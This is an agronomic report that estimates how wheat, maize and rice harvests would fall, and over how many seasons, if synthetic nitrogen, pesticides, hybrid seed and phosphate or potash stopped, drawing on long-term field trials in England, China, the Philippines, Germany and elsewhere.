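Stewart, Dibb and colleagues (2005), in *The contribution of commercial fertilizer nutrients to food production*, reviewed long-term trials covering 362 crop seasons. They attributed roughly 40–60% of yield to fertilizer in the United States and England, and more in the tropics. Michigan State University's *Challenges to feeding the seven billion and beyond* reproduces their averages for three wheat trials:

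| Trial | Period | Nutrients the control lacked | Share of wheat yield attributed to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magruder Plots, Oklahoma | 1930–2000 | Nitrogen and phosphorus | 40% |
| Sanborn Field, Missouri | 1889–1998 | Nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium | 62% |
| Broadbalk, England | up to 1995 | Nitrogen only | 64% |

Only the Broadbalk figure is for the loss from withholding nitrogen alone. The Magruder loss is the smallest even though the control lacked two nutrients, probably because dry weather in Oklahoma often limits the fertilized wheat as well. A small percentage loss is weak evidence of fertile soil, because it can also mean that the fertilized crop did poorly.

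The university's page labels each figure an "average increase", but the figures are the share of the fertilized yield due to fertilizer. The 64% for Broadbalk therefore means that unfertilized wheat yielded 36% as much as fertilized wheat, not the 61% that a 64% increase over the control would imply. This fits the older record, in which unfertilized wheat yielded about 1 tonne and fertilized wheat a little under 3, but it is well above the 10–25% in the table of recent varieties.

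The trials do not support the broader claim at the top of the same page that fertilizer accounts for 40–60% of "cereal food production". They compare fertilized plots with unfertilized ones, whereas national production includes farms that use little fertilizer, farms that use manure, and cereals other than wheat.

The tropical trials in the review were in the Amazon basin, where farmers cut and burn forest to clear land. The ash feeds the first crops, but a few years of cultivation almost exhaust the soil's nutrients, and an unfertilized crop can then nearly fail. Control plots on such acid soils commonly receive no nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium or lime, so their yield losses reflect the soil's general poverty and cannot be attributed to a nitrogen shortage.

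### A Chinese trial on black soil

Going without fertilizer reduced yields much less at Harbin in north-east China, where researchers have grown wheat, soybeans and maize in rotation since 1979. Ma, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Response of Crop Yield and Productivity Contribution Rate to Long-Term Different Fertilization*, report 36 years of harvests. Plots without any fertilizer averaged 68% of the fully fertilized yield, and plots that lacked only nitrogen averaged 79%.

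The averages do not show the plots' long decline. In years 25–36, the unfertilized plots produced 51% of the full yield and the plots without nitrogen 70%. The Harbin site is on black soil, which is rich in organic matter and can release nitrogen for decades. The cold climate, with a mean temperature of 3.5 °C, also slows the breakdown of organic matter. Broadbalk had been ploughland since at least 1623, so it had little of this reserve left when Lawes began his experiment.

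At Harbin, wheat without nitrogen fertilizer yielded about 60% as much as fully fertilized wheat, maize about 80%, and soybeans, which are legumes, more than 95%. The soybeans help explain why the rotation as a whole did so well. Harbin is therefore better evidence than Broadbalk for farms that already grow legumes on good soil, but worse for land that grows cereals every year.

### Flooded rice

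Rice in flooded paddies loses less yield than wheat or maize when it receives no nitrogen. The International Rice Research Institute has grown up to three rice crops a year on one field at Los Baños in the Philippines since the 1960s, and the plots there that never receive nitrogen have kept producing rice for decades. In long-running trials across Asia, unfertilized paddies commonly yield at least half as much as fertilized ones.

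Standing water explains most of the difference. Cyanobacteria, which use sunlight to fix nitrogen, live in the floodwater and on the mud, and other nitrogen-fixing bacteria live around the roots. Ladha and colleagues estimate that nitrogen-fixing bacteria supplied about 22 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year to rice, and 13 each to wheat and maize. A tonne of rice with its straw takes up roughly 17 kilograms of nitrogen, and a tonne of wheat roughly 25. At those rates the bacteria alone could support about 1.3 tonnes of rice per hectare but only half a tonne of wheat.

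Flooding also protects the nitrogen already in the soil. Air hardly penetrates the mud, so microbes break down roots and stubble slowly and the soil keeps more of its organic matter. The nitrogen they release stays mostly as ammonium because bacteria need oxygen to turn it into nitrate. Ammonium clings to clay, while water can wash nitrate away. Farmers also work the wet soil into a dense layer that slows drainage. Irrigation water brings in small amounts of dissolved nutrients, and flooding makes some of the soil's phosphorus easier for roots to take up.

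These advantages depend on keeping the field wet. If a paddy dries out, bacteria convert ammonium to nitrate, and much of the nitrate escapes as nitrogen gas when the field floods again. A paddy that relies on electric or diesel pumps could therefore lose both its water and part of its natural nitrogen supply if inputs stopped. Rice grown on dry land lacks these advantages, so without fertilizer it behaves more like wheat or maize.

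### What unfertilized plots cannot show

These trials measure long-term yields, after the soil has adjusted to going without fertilizer. If fertilizer use stopped, most farmland would still have nitrogen in the soil from earlier applications. Rothamsted Research's *Broadbalk Winter Wheat* (2018) reports that oats grown without nitrogen in 2011–2015 yielded 2.1 tonnes per hectare after wheat that had received none, 3.2 after wheat given 192 kilograms per hectare and 5.5 after wheat given 288.

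In another respect the controls are too favourable, because Rothamsted's staff still plough the unfertilized plots with tractors, sow fresh seed of modern varieties, spray most of them with herbicides and harvest them with a combine. The plots therefore show yields on a farm that loses added nutrients but keeps its other inputs. An episode at Broadbalk hints at the effect of losing other inputs too. Weeds spread after farm workers left for the First World War, and by the 1920s yields had fallen on every treatment, fertilized or not.

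Broadbalk's unfertilized strip also gets little nitrogen from other sources. It receives about 10 kilograms per hectare a year from the air, plus whatever its soil bacteria fix. Without synthetic fertilizer, the world's cropland would for some time still receive 80 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, or a little over 50 kilograms per hectare, which is far more than the strip gets. This is the main reason wheat on the strip can lose over three quarters of its yield when fertilizer supplies about half of the nitrogen in the world's cereals. Broadbalk's losses are closest to those of a farm that grows only cereals and has no animals.

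Most long-term trials are in Europe and North America. Johnston and Poulton think there are probably too few to cover the world's different soils and climates, and they count fewer in South America and Africa than elsewhere. Many African farmers apply so little nitrogen that they would lose little yield without it, while intensive farms in Brazil fertilize naturally poor soils and could lose a great deal. Yields from English wheat trials can't be used to estimate the loss in either case.

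## The first harvest and later harvests after nitrogen stops

English wheat that receives no nitrogen fertilizer may yield 5 tonnes per hectare or less than 2, depending largely on how long the field has gone without it. Van Grinsven, Ebanyat and colleagues (2022) compared two sets of trials in *Establishing long-term nitrogen response of global cereals to assess sustainable fertilizer rates*. In 15 trials on commercial wheat fields across England between 1994 and 1998, plots left without nitrogen for one season yielded about 5.0 tonnes. On the Broadbalk plots that never receive nitrogen, wheat in rotation averaged 1.7 tonnes from 1985 to 2018. With ample nitrogen, wheat reached the same maximum of 9.1 tonnes in both sets.

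Yield was therefore about 45% below its maximum in the first harvest without nitrogen, and about 81% below it on soil that had fully adjusted. The first figure is a first-season response, the yield change in the first harvest after the fertilizer rate changes, when earlier fertilizer still enriches the soil. The second is a long-term response, the yield change once the soil has adjusted to the new rate, which can take decades. A ban that lasts about one season, like Sri Lanka's in 2021, tests only the first-season response.

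The two yields come from different fields, so time may not explain the whole gap between them. The commercial trials covered the main arable areas of England, with no record of what had grown on each field before. Some of the farms may have used manure or grown legumes, which would have raised the yield without fertilizer. Yields also depend heavily on the weather. On Broadbalk, the estimated yield without nitrogen ranged from 0.2 to 3.6 tonnes from year to year, so a single harvest after a halt could be much better or worse than average.

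### What earlier fertilizer leaves in the soil

Researchers can follow fertilizer through a field by labelling it with nitrogen-15, a rare, heavier form of nitrogen that plants use in the same way as the ordinary kind. Johnston and Poulton report that in such experiments at Rothamsted, crops took up about half of the fertilizer nitrogen in the year it was applied. About a quarter was lost to water or air, and a quarter stayed in the soil. By autumn, only about 1% of the spring dose was still in mineral form, which roots can absorb. Almost all the rest of the fertilizer nitrogen in the soil was in organic matter such as roots, stubble and microbes. Later crops can use it only as microbes break down that matter, releasing the nitrogen over many years in shrinking amounts.

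Some fertilizer nitrogen stays in the soil for decades. Sebilo and colleagues (2013) followed labelled fertilizer for three decades in lysimeters, enclosed blocks of soil from which researchers can collect the draining water. According to *Field-scale monitoring of nitrate leaching in agriculture*, 12–15% of the nitrogen was still in soil organic matter at the end. *Fate of Fertilizer Nitrogen in the Field 2 Years After Biochar Application* gives the same range for a tracer study of more than 20 years, and puts total uptake by crops at 61–65%. If the first crop took about half, as at Rothamsted, all the later crops together took up only another 11–15% of the dose. Nitrogen that stays in the soil for thirty years has fed no crop in that time, so this long-lived residue would add little to the first few harvests after fertilizer stops.

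One dose of fertilizer leaves little nitrogen for later crops, but the remains of yearly doses add up. Vonk, Hijbeek and colleagues measured this accumulated effect in nine long-term cereal trials in Europe and North America (*The legacy effect of synthetic N fertiliser*, 2022). Crops took up 42% of a year's fertilizer nitrogen in the season it was applied. They also got extra nitrogen from soil enriched by earlier fertilizer, equal to about 22% of a year's dose, plus or minus 9 points. At 190 kilograms per hectare a year, that is about 41 kilograms per hectare. Winter wheat gained more than maize, possibly because it grows for longer and has deeper, finer roots.

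In the three trials with soil measurements, fertilized topsoil contained only 10% more nitrogen than unfertilized topsoil, but crops obtained 86% more nitrogen from it. Vonk and colleagues conclude that long-term fertilizer use changes the composition of soil nitrogen more than its amount. The extra nitrogen seems to be in material that microbes break down easily. This reserve feeds the next crop well but should run down quickly once farmers stop applying fertilizer.

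In British tracer trials that Vonk and colleagues cite, the soil released about 10% of a nitrogen dose in the year after application, 3% in the next year, and 1% in each year after that. If the 1% releases continue for ten years, a field with a long history of fertilizer gets 23% of a yearly dose from its earlier doses combined, close to the 22% that Vonk and colleagues measured. In the first season after fertilizer stops, the field would still get 23%. The share would fall to 13% in the second season and 10% in the third, then by one percentage point a year.

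The table applies this pattern to wheat that had received 190 kilograms of nitrogen a year. It starts from the 1.7 tonnes that Broadbalk yields without fertilizer. It assumes that the crop takes up all the released nitrogen and that wheat short of nitrogen, which has less protein than usual, needs about 20 kilograms of it for each tonne of grain and its straw.

| Harvest after the last fertilizer | Nitrogen from earlier fertilizer (kg/ha) | Estimated wheat yield (t/ha) |
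|---|---|---|
| 1st | 44 | 3.9 |
| 2nd | 25 | 2.9 |
| 4th | 17 | 2.6 |
| 8th | 10 | 2.2 |
| 13th | 0 | 1.7 |

The first harvest in this calculation is 43% of the maximum, lower than the 55% on commercial farms. One likely reason is that ordinary farmland still has organic matter that Broadbalk's unfertilized strips lost long ago. This older organic matter would last more than ten years, so yields on a typical English farm would probably start higher and fall more slowly than in the table.

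### Trials that withheld nitrogen

The best test would be to stop synthetic nitrogen on plots that had received it for decades and weigh every harvest afterwards, but few experiments have done this. Two long-term German trials stopped manure instead. LTEhub Halle's *Eternal rye* (2023) reports that some plots at Halle stopped receiving manure in 1952, and UFZ's *Extended Static Fertilization Experiment Bad Lauchstädt* reports the same for part of the field there in 1978. Manure adds organic matter directly and leaves a larger reserve than mineral fertilizer, so yields on these plots would fall more slowly than after a loss of synthetic nitrogen.

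Researchers withheld nitrogen for one season on Broadbalk. Vonk and colleagues report that wheat on a plot that used to receive 192 kilograms took up 29 kilograms more nitrogen than wheat on a plot that had never had any. This was the largest difference in the test, and weeds made the results hard to interpret. At 20 kilograms of nitrogen per tonne of grain, the extra nitrogen would add about 1.5 tonnes to the long-term yield and bring the first harvest to a little over 3 tonnes, or about 35% of the maximum.

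The oats grown without nitrogen on the same field also benefited from earlier fertilizer, gaining about three times as much after wheat given 288 kilograms as after wheat given 192. So farms that apply more nitrogen than their crops can use probably have a much larger cushion for the first harvest than farms that apply just enough.

Past fertilizer added less to later yields in Scandinavia. Petersen, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating the crop response to fertilizer nitrogen residues in long-continued field experiments*, used five trials in which each plot had received the same nitrogen rate every year for more than three decades. They divided the plots and gave each part a different rate for one test year. Each kilogram per hectare in the old yearly rate added only 5 kilograms of spring barley per hectare in the test year. In the first season without fertilizer, a farmer who had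 applied 100 kilograms per hectare a year for thirty years would therefore harvest half a tonne per hectare more than one who had never applied any.

Suarez-Tapia, Thomsen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual N effect of long-term applications of cattle slurry using winter wheat*, found even less benefit to wheat from earlier mineral nitrogen, with a negligible effect over two test years. In the first year, wheat on land with a history of cattle slurry needed 36 kilograms less fertilizer nitrogen per hectare to reach its best yield. Yields of unfertilized wheat differed little between most of the earlier treatments. On land like this, almost all of the long-term loss would come in the first harvest.

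Chen, Yamagishi and Kishino (2014), in *Bayesian Inference of Baseline Fertility and Treatment Effects*, describe a trial in Tokyo in which researchers grew maize, barley and soybeans on volcanic soil from 1980. Each fertilized maize or barley crop received 120 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, and some plots also received manure. The researchers stopped applying both after the barley harvest of 2008 and followed the land for two more years. In 2010, the last year of the trial, maize yields hardly differed between plots that had received fertilizer for 28 years and plots that had never received any.

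The Tokyo field grew two crops a year, so four crops had drawn on the reserve before the 2010 maize. Chen and colleagues attribute the similar yields to the end of the applications, which would mean that the benefit of earlier fertilizer ran out within two years. But a single harvest is weak evidence, and similar yields do not show how far yields on the formerly fertilized plots had fallen.

Sugarcane on a clay soil in Brazil lost its nitrogen supply much more slowly. In *Long-term N fertilization reduces uptake of N from fertilizer*, Joris, Vitti and colleagues (2020) withheld nitrogen from some plots for three seasons on land that had grown cane for 20 years, then gave every plot the same dose of labelled nitrogen. Cane on the previously unfertilized plots took 161 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare from the soil, only 11% less than the 181 kilograms it took on plots fertilized throughout.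 Sugarcane had two advantages over wheat. It grows for about a year between cuts, so its roots can collect nitrogen in every season, and the harvesters left its straw on the field.

### The long-term response curve

Once the soil has adjusted, the yield depends on how much nitrogen still reaches the crop. Van Grinsven and colleagues derived a general curve for this from 25 trials of wheat, maize and barley in Europe, Asia and North America. They first fitted a curve to each trial's yields at different fertilizer rates and extended it back to the point where the yield would be zero. The distance between that point and a fertilizer rate of zero gives the soil nitrogen supply, which averaged 30 kilograms per hectare on Broadbalk and was 88 at the most fertile site. They then added this supply to the fertilizer rate, divided each yield by the maximum for its trial, and fitted a single curve to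 all the results:

Yr = −1.870 × 10⁻⁵ N² + 8.768 × 10⁻³ N

Yr is the yield relative to the maximum, and N is the total available nitrogen from fertilizer and soil, in kilograms per hectare. The second term raises the yield with each kilogram, and the first term makes each further kilogram add less than the one before. The curve peaks at about 234 kilograms per hectare.

Take a field that receives 190 kilograms of fertilizer nitrogen and gets another 30 from the soil:

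- With all its fertilizer, N is 220 and Yr is 1.929 − 0.905 = 1.024. The result is slightly above 1 because the curve is an average fit to many trials.
- With half the fertilizer, N is 125 and Yr is 1.096 − 0.292 = 0.804, a loss of about 21%.
- With no fertilizer, N is 30 and Yr is 0.263 − 0.017 = 0.246, a loss of about 76%.

The same steps give the losses for other fields. The last row uses the world's average fertilizer rate of 87 kilograms.

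| Fertilizer nitrogen (kg/ha) | Soil supply (kg/ha) | Long-term loss if fertilizer is halved | Long-term loss if fertilizer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 30 | 21% | 76% |
| 130 | 88 | 12% | 39% |
| 87 | 30 | 29% | 68% |

The loss depends heavily on how much nitrogen the soil supplies. The first two fields start with almost the same total nitrogen and relative yield, but the one on poorer soil loses about twice as much when the fertilizer stops. A field with a low fertilizer rate, as in the last row, has less to lose overall but loses more when the rate is halved, because it has no surplus nitrogen.

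The shape of the curve also affects how farmers should share a limited supply. If only half the usual fertilizer is available for many fields like the one in the first row, giving every field half its normal rate reduces total production by 21%. Giving half the fields their full rate and the others none reduces it by 38%. A partial shortage therefore reduces production much more when some farmers can buy all they want and others can buy none.

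Van Grinsven and colleagues tested the curve by leaving out one trial at a time and predicting its yields from the rest, with a typical error of about half a tonne per hectare. The nitrogen needed to reach the maximum yield was unrelated to the size of that maximum. It varied between sites from 143 to 307 kilograms, while maximum yields ranged from under 3 tonnes to almost 13. A dry site and a well-watered one with the same nitrogen supply would therefore lose about the same percentage of their harvest, although the well-watered one would lose far more grain.

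The curve does not fit flooded rice, which gets more nitrogen from bacteria. It includes no trials from Africa or Latin America, although it agreed reasonably well with separate data from sub-Saharan Africa. Crops in the trials had enough of the other nutrients, so the curve gives the loss from lack of nitrogen alone. Predictions for a particular field depend heavily on how much nitrogen its soil supplies, which few farmers have measured.

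Forecasts based on ordinary one-year trials would miss much of the long-term loss. Van Grinsven and colleagues calculate that, at Dutch prices, the first-season response makes wheat look profitable with as little as 14 kilograms of fertilizer nitrogen per hectare. The long-term response raises that minimum to 61 kilograms. Using the long-term response also lowered their estimate of world maize production by about 20% for the same fertilizer use. They conclude that current maize production relies on depleting the soil's nitrogen. If so, farmers are already using up some of the soil nitrogen that would limit the drop in harvests if fertilizer stopped.

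### How many harvests the fall takes

On the loams and clays that grow most of northern Europe's wheat, most of the yield loss would come in the first harvest, followed by a slow decline over later years. In the English comparison, yields eventually fall from 9.1 to 1.7 tonnes per hectare, a loss of 7.4 tonnes. Even with the higher first-harvest yield of the commercial farms, 4.1 tonnes of that loss, or about 55%, comes in the first harvest. The share rises to about 80% if the first harvest yields only the 3 tonnes or so implied by the Broadbalk test.

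The slow part of the decline could last from about ten years to several decades. Herbst, Schmidt and Merbach (2017), in *Die Entwicklung des Ertragsniveaus im „Ewigen Roggenbau“ in Halle/S. seit 1879*, report that rye yields at Halle fell from the start of the trial until about 1920, then stayed roughly level until the 1960s. A forty-year decline would fit a slow loss of soil nitrogen, but yields on the fertilized plots seem to have fallen too, so nitrogen cannot be the only cause.

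Soils with a large stock of organic matter sustain yields much longer. On the black soil at Harbin, the reported averages imply that plots without nitrogen fertilizer produced about 84% of the full yield over the first 24 years, before dropping to 70% in the last 12. A farm on the same soil without soybeans in its rotation would lose more yield.

Sandy tropical soils are at the other extreme. The best-documented case is a nine-year maize trial at Domboshawa in Zimbabwe, on soil that is 73% sand and low in organic matter. *Why organic resources and current fertilizer formulations in Southern Africa cannot sustain* (Mtangadura, Mtambanengwe and colleagues, 2017) reports that plots treated each year with manure, green leaves, maize stalks or sawdust yielded 5–8 tonnes per hectare in the first year and 0.1–6 tonnes by the ninth. Most of the fall came in the first five years.

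Drought explains part of the fall in yields. Yields were lowest in the fifth and sixth seasons, which had 682 and 612 millimetres of rain, compared with an average of 891. But yields had begun to fall before the dry years, and when the rain returned in the seventh to ninth seasons they recovered only slightly and stayed well below those of the first four. The lasting loss must therefore have come from the soil.

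However, the soil mainly lacked nutrients other than nitrogen. Half of the plots received 120 kilograms of nitrogen fertilizer per hectare every year, and their yields also fell, though less than on the plots without it. Total soil nitrogen rose where the researchers added organic material. Low yields were associated with low calcium, magnesium and potassium and with more acid soil, and nitrogen fertilizer made the loss of calcium worse. The field had also gone unfertilized before the trial, so it had no reserve from earlier fertilizer. The trial is good evidence that a sandy soil can lose much of its fertility within five harvests, but it does not measure what happens when farmers stop applying nitrogen.

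Taken together, the trials support only rough estimates:

| Soil | Harvests until more than half of the loss has occurred | Harvests until yields level off |
|---|---|---|
| Sandy, with little organic matter | 1–2 | about 5 |
| Loam or clay under cereals in a temperate climate | 1 | 10 to several decades |
| Black soil rich in organic matter | 10–20 | several decades |

The estimate for sandy soils is the least certain, because it is based on their small reserve of organic matter and on a trial in which other nutrients ran out. Vonk and colleagues found no suitable trials outside temperate climates. In their data, earlier fertilizer had a somewhat larger effect in trials that had run for more than 80 years than in trials of 5 to 21 years, but the difference could be due to chance. It is therefore unclear whether the reserve takes one decade or many to build up, or how long it takes to disappear.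 Sørensen, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) likewise write that little is known about how long mineral fertilizer nitrogen remains available in soil.

The estimates are also given in harvests rather than years. Where farmers grow two crops a year, as in much of southern China and the Ganges plain, the reserve could run out in fewer years than on a European farm with the same soil.

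## Phosphate, pesticides and seed

Losing pesticides can reduce the harvest of a crop already in the ground, while losing hybrid seed has no effect until the next sowing. Losing phosphate and potash takes longest to affect harvests, because a well-fertilized soil can supply both nutrients for years after the farmer stops applying them.

### Crop losses to weeds, pests and diseases

*Food security*, an article on how science could raise harvests, cites the plant scientist Erich-Christian Oerke's widely used 2006 estimates of crop losses to pests. Farmers lose an estimated 26–29% of their wheat and soybeans and 30–40% of their maize, rice and potatoes, even with pest control. Without effective protection, losses could reach 50% for wheat and more for other crops.

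Agronomists call the first set of figures actual losses and the second potential losses. Both are percentages of the yield a field would give without pests. Wheat farmers who already lose 28% harvest 72% of that yield, so if their losses rose to 50%, their harvest would fall by about 31%, not half.

Field trials in China point to a similar loss. *Evaluation of pest control contributions to the production of three major grain crops in China* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 2024 yields from 149 locations in 15 provinces. At each location, some plots had strict pest control, some had the farmers' usual control, and some had none. Another plot had only weed control, so the researchers could estimate weed damage separately.

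| Crop | Yield attributed to all pest control | Average loss to weeds alone | Range of weed losses between provinces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 28% | 8% | 6–13% |
| Rice | 36% | 14% | 5–34% |
| Maize | 29% | 15% | 7–33% |

The percentages are shares of the yield under strict control. They would be a percentage point or two higher as shares of what farmers actually harvest. Weeds did the most damage in the north-east, where they cut the rice and maize harvests in Heilongjiang province by about a third.

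A region-wide halt could be worse than these trials suggest. Each unprotected plot covered only a fifteenth of a hectare, and farmers around it were still spraying, so fewer insects and fungal spores would have reached it than if everyone had stopped. The researchers also changed sites from year to year, so the results cover only a first season without control, whereas weeds take a few years to build up. On the other hand, the government agency that ran the trials also promotes pest control, and it used only one unprotected plot of each kind per location.

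*Agricultural intensification and climate change have increased the threat from weeds* (Storkey, Mead and colleagues, 2021) compared Broadbalk wheat that has never had herbicide with neighbouring wheat that has, at six nitrogen rates. Weeds took a larger share of the yield on plots with more nitrogen. At the lowest rate, 48 kilograms per hectare, wild legumes among the weeds sometimes helped the wheat by fixing nitrogen. Losing herbicides and fertilizer together would therefore reduce yields by less than separate estimates for each imply, which is a problem for global models that include a separate term for pesticides.

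Storkey and colleagues also found that potential losses to weeds have grown since 1969. They attribute the increase to shorter wheat varieties, which shade weeds less, and to growing seasons that are about 2 °C warmer. Harvests from before herbicides are therefore a poor guide to how modern wheat would do without them.

### Weeding by hand

Potential losses overstate the effect of a real withdrawal because they leave out what farmers would do instead. They could weed by hand, rotate crops, sow later or choose disease-resistant varieties. Rothamsted's workers kept the Broadbalk experiment going before herbicides by weeding by hand, and Johnston and Poulton report that from 1926 they also left a different fifth of the field unsown each year to control weeds.

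Hand weeding suits small farms much better than large ones. Hoeing a hectare of maize once might take one person 15 days, a rough figure that varies with the soil and the weeds. Two people could hoe one hectare in about a week, but a 400-hectare farm in the US Midwest would need 6,000 days of work. Weeds do most of their damage in the first weeks of growth, so a farm that may normally employ two or three people would need about 200 for a month. A tractor pulling hoes between the rows could replace most of these workers if the farm had the hoes and the diesel.

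Hoeing does not control rust fungi or stem borers. In 2022, an earlier round of the Chinese trials excluded weeds and attributed 20% of grain yields to controlling insects and diseases. Farmers who weeded thoroughly but had no other protection would lose roughly that much. Rotation could reduce the loss from the next crop onwards, while a resistant variety would help only once growers had multiplied enough seed. Sri Lanka's 2021 ban covered pesticides as well as fertilizer, but it was too short to show how well such changes work.

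### Why saved hybrid maize yields less

Each maize plant has two copies of every gene. To make an inbred line, breeders pollinate plants with their own pollen for several generations, until the two copies match. Inbred plants are weak because some of their genes have two harmful copies and no working one to compensate. *Breeding Diploid F1 Hybrid Potatoes for Propagation from Botanical Seed (TPS)*, which compares potato breeding with maize breeding, describes an experiment in which yield fell by 75% over 20 generations of self-pollination.

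Crossing two different inbred lines restores the vigour. Wherever the lines differ, the hybrid gets one copy from each, and a working copy can mask a harmful one. But when hybrid plants pollinate each other, about half of those genes end up with matching copies again in the seed they produce. A farmer who sows this seed should therefore lose about half of the hybrid's advantage over its parents. Aguilar, Lamkey and Edwards (2026), in *Dual genetic mechanisms of heterosis*, write the expected yields for a cross of two inbred lines as:

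- Average of the parents: μ − ½d
- Hybrid: μ + ½d
- Seed saved from the hybrid: μ

Here d is the hybrid's advantage over the average of its parents, and μ is the yield halfway between the two.

Aguilar and colleagues tested this at five sites in Iowa in 2007 and 2008. Their results for six crosses of inbred lines imply average yields of about 4.4 tonnes per hectare for the parents and 10.3 for the hybrids. The predicted loss from saving seed is half the difference, or 3.0 tonnes. The measured loss averaged 3.4 tonnes, about a third of the hybrid yield, and ranged from 2.2 to 4.1 tonnes. Crosses between mixed populations of maize, whose plants are less inbred, lost only 1.2–2.2 tonnes.

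The loss would affect most of the maize in rich countries. Hybrids made from two inbred lines already accounted for over 85% of US production in 1990. But the loss should happen only once, because wind carries maize pollen and plants mostly mate with their neighbours. A farmer who keeps seed from many plants each year should therefore see little further decline.

The trial fields were also well fertilized. Maize short of nitrogen would lose fewer tonnes, and it is unclear whether it would still lose a third of its yield.

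There would be no shortage of grain to sow. At the density used in Iowa, a hectare of maize takes about 21 kilograms of seed, so the grain from one good hectare could sow several hundred hectares. The main practical problem is that many large farms dry their grain in very hot air, which can kill the seed.

### Seed stocks, wheat and rice

Seed companies could restart hybrid production on little land, but they would need the right parent lines and a full growing season. They plant the two lines in separate rows and remove the tassels, which carry the pollen, from the rows that will bear the seed. *Ms44-SPT*, a study of seed production in sub-Saharan Africa, estimates that removing tassels by hand lowers the seed yield by 14%. A hectare that could have produced 5 tonnes of seed would then produce 4.3, still enough to sow about 200 hectares. Most African hybrids need two rounds of crossing,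 so restarting from the inbred lines would take longer.

Companies grow seed in the season before farmers sow it. If a halt began in the northern winter, most of the seed for spring would already be in warehouses, and the main difficulty would be delivering it. A halt in early summer could ruin the fields growing the next year's seed. Companies also keep unsold seed as insurance against a poor season, though they rarely publish how much. This seed can last several years in a cool, dry store, but cooling the store takes electricity.

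Wheat and rice growers depend much less on seed companies. The flowers of both crops mostly pollinate themselves, so ordinary varieties are inbred and their seed grows into nearly identical plants. Farmers can save and replant it for years, although they have to keep out weed seeds and diseased grain. Hybrid rice, which is common in China, is an exception because its saved seed yields less, as with maize.

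Saving seed leaves less grain to eat. Sowing wheat takes about 150 kilograms of seed per hectare, or 2% of an 8-tonne harvest. If yields fell to 1.7 tonnes per hectare, as in Broadbalk's unfertilized wheat, seed would take 9%.

### Reserves of phosphate and potash

Phosphate binds to iron, aluminium and calcium in the soil, so little of it washes away. Unlike nitrogen, it does not escape as a gas. *The response of soil Olsen-P to the P budgets* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that crops in China use only 10–25% of phosphate fertilizer in the season farmers apply it. Most of the rest builds up in the soil, which releases some of it as roots take up phosphate from the soil water.

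The soil's phosphate reserve can last for generations. On a field at Rothamsted called the Exhaustion Land, some plots received phosphate and potash from 1856 to 1901 and none afterwards. Johnston and Poulton report that these plots still yielded 2.7 tonnes of barley per hectare in 1980–1983, compared with 1.1 tonnes on plots that had received neither since 1856. All of this barley received nitrogen fertilizer. On Broadbalk, the main nitrogen plots have received no phosphate since 2001 because the soil already contained more than the wheat needed. Wheat given the most nitrogen yielded as much in 2013–2018 as in the late 1990s.

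Soil scientists often measure available phosphorus with the Olsen test, which records how much a bicarbonate solution extracts per kilogram of soil. Johnston and Poulton suggest that about 20 milligrams per kilogram is enough for arable crops and grass in most of the UK, but the requirement depends on the soil's structure. In one Rothamsted experiment, barley needed 16 milligrams on soil rich in organic matter and 45 on soil with less.

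Zhang and colleagues followed three Chinese sites from 1990 to 2012 and found that, without phosphate, available phosphorus fell by 0.11–0.39 milligrams a year. *Changes in Olsen Phosphorus Concentration and Its Response to Phosphorus Balance in Black Soils* (2015) reports a faster fall at Harbin, of 1.1–1.2 milligrams a year over the first 16 years. The average there over 31 years was only 0.49–0.65 milligrams a year, so the decline slowed as the reserve shrank. At 0.5 to 1.1 milligrams a year, a soil that started at 30 milligrams would take 9 to 20 years to reach 20.

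None of the three sites had a reserve that large. The table compares their average yields with and without phosphate, on plots that all received nitrogen and potash.

| Site | Available phosphorus in 1990 (mg/kg) | Crop | Without phosphate (t/ha) | With phosphate (t/ha) | Yield without phosphate as a share of yield with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gongzhuling, north-east China | 11.8 | Maize | 7.95 | 9.02 | 88% |
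| Zhengzhou, central China | 6.5 | Maize | 4.07 | 6.82 | 60% |
| Zhengzhou, central China | 6.5 | Wheat | 2.91 | 6.53 | 45% |
| Qiyang, southern China | 4.7 | Maize | 1.18 | 2.88 | 41% |
| Qiyang, southern China | 4.7 | Wheat | 0.47 | 1.04 | 45% |

At Qiyang, yields without phosphate were close to zero after 15 years, but lack of phosphate was only part of the cause. Years of nitrogen fertilizer had made the soil very acid, and Zhang and colleagues blame the acidity for almost eliminating the harvest from 2006 to 2012. Plots that also received phosphate became just as acid, and their yields declined too after ten years. Comparing the two sets of plots suggests that the lack of phosphate reduced yields by somewhat more than half. Farmers who lost nitrogen and phosphate together would not acidify their soil in this way, so Qiyang is a poor guide to how quickly yields would collapse after a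 halt.

Fertile soils decline far more slowly. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Molecular speciation and transformation of soil legacy phosphorus*, studied 27 years of maize on a Chinese black soil that received nitrogen and potash but no phosphate. They estimated that the soil could support the crop for about 20 years before yields fell by more than 10%.

If farmers lost nitrogen fertilizer as well, the phosphate in the soil would last longer, because smaller crops remove less of it. At Gongzhuling, maize given nitrogen and potash had removed 640 kilograms of phosphorus per hectare by the end of the trial, while unfertilized maize had removed 290.

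In *Soil phosphorus stocks could prolong global reserves and improve water quality*, McDowell and Haygarth (2025) estimate that the world's cropland contains about 254 million tonnes of phosphorus that plants can readily use. That is about 12 times what farmers apply in a year. Another 3 billion tonnes are in forms that crops can use only slowly or not at all. Liu, Yang and colleagues cite estimates that phosphorus from past surpluses could meet the world's crop demand for 9–22 years, depending on how much of it is available to crops.

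These soil reserves vary widely from place to place. *Phosphorus applications adjusted to optimal crop yields can help sustain global phosphorus reserves* (McDowell, Pletnyakov and Haygarth, 2024) compared soils with the needs of improved grassland and 28 major crops, and found that 73% of the land already had less phosphorus than the best yields require. Farmers there have little or no reserve to draw on, and some would lose yield in the first season without phosphate fertilizer. The largest reserves are in places with a long history of heavy fertilizer use, such as Europe, North America and China. Those places also depend heavily on synthetic nitrogen, so many of their farms would run short of nitrogen long before phosphate.

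There is less evidence on potash. Clay soils hold potassium between their mineral layers and release it slowly, while sandy soils hold little and lose it to rain. Most of the potassium in a cereal crop is in the straw, so a farmer who removes only the grain leaves most of it in the field. Farmers who burned straw for fuel or fed it to animals during a shortage would deplete the soil's potassium faster, unless they returned the ash or manure to the field.

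## Diesel for fieldwork and transport

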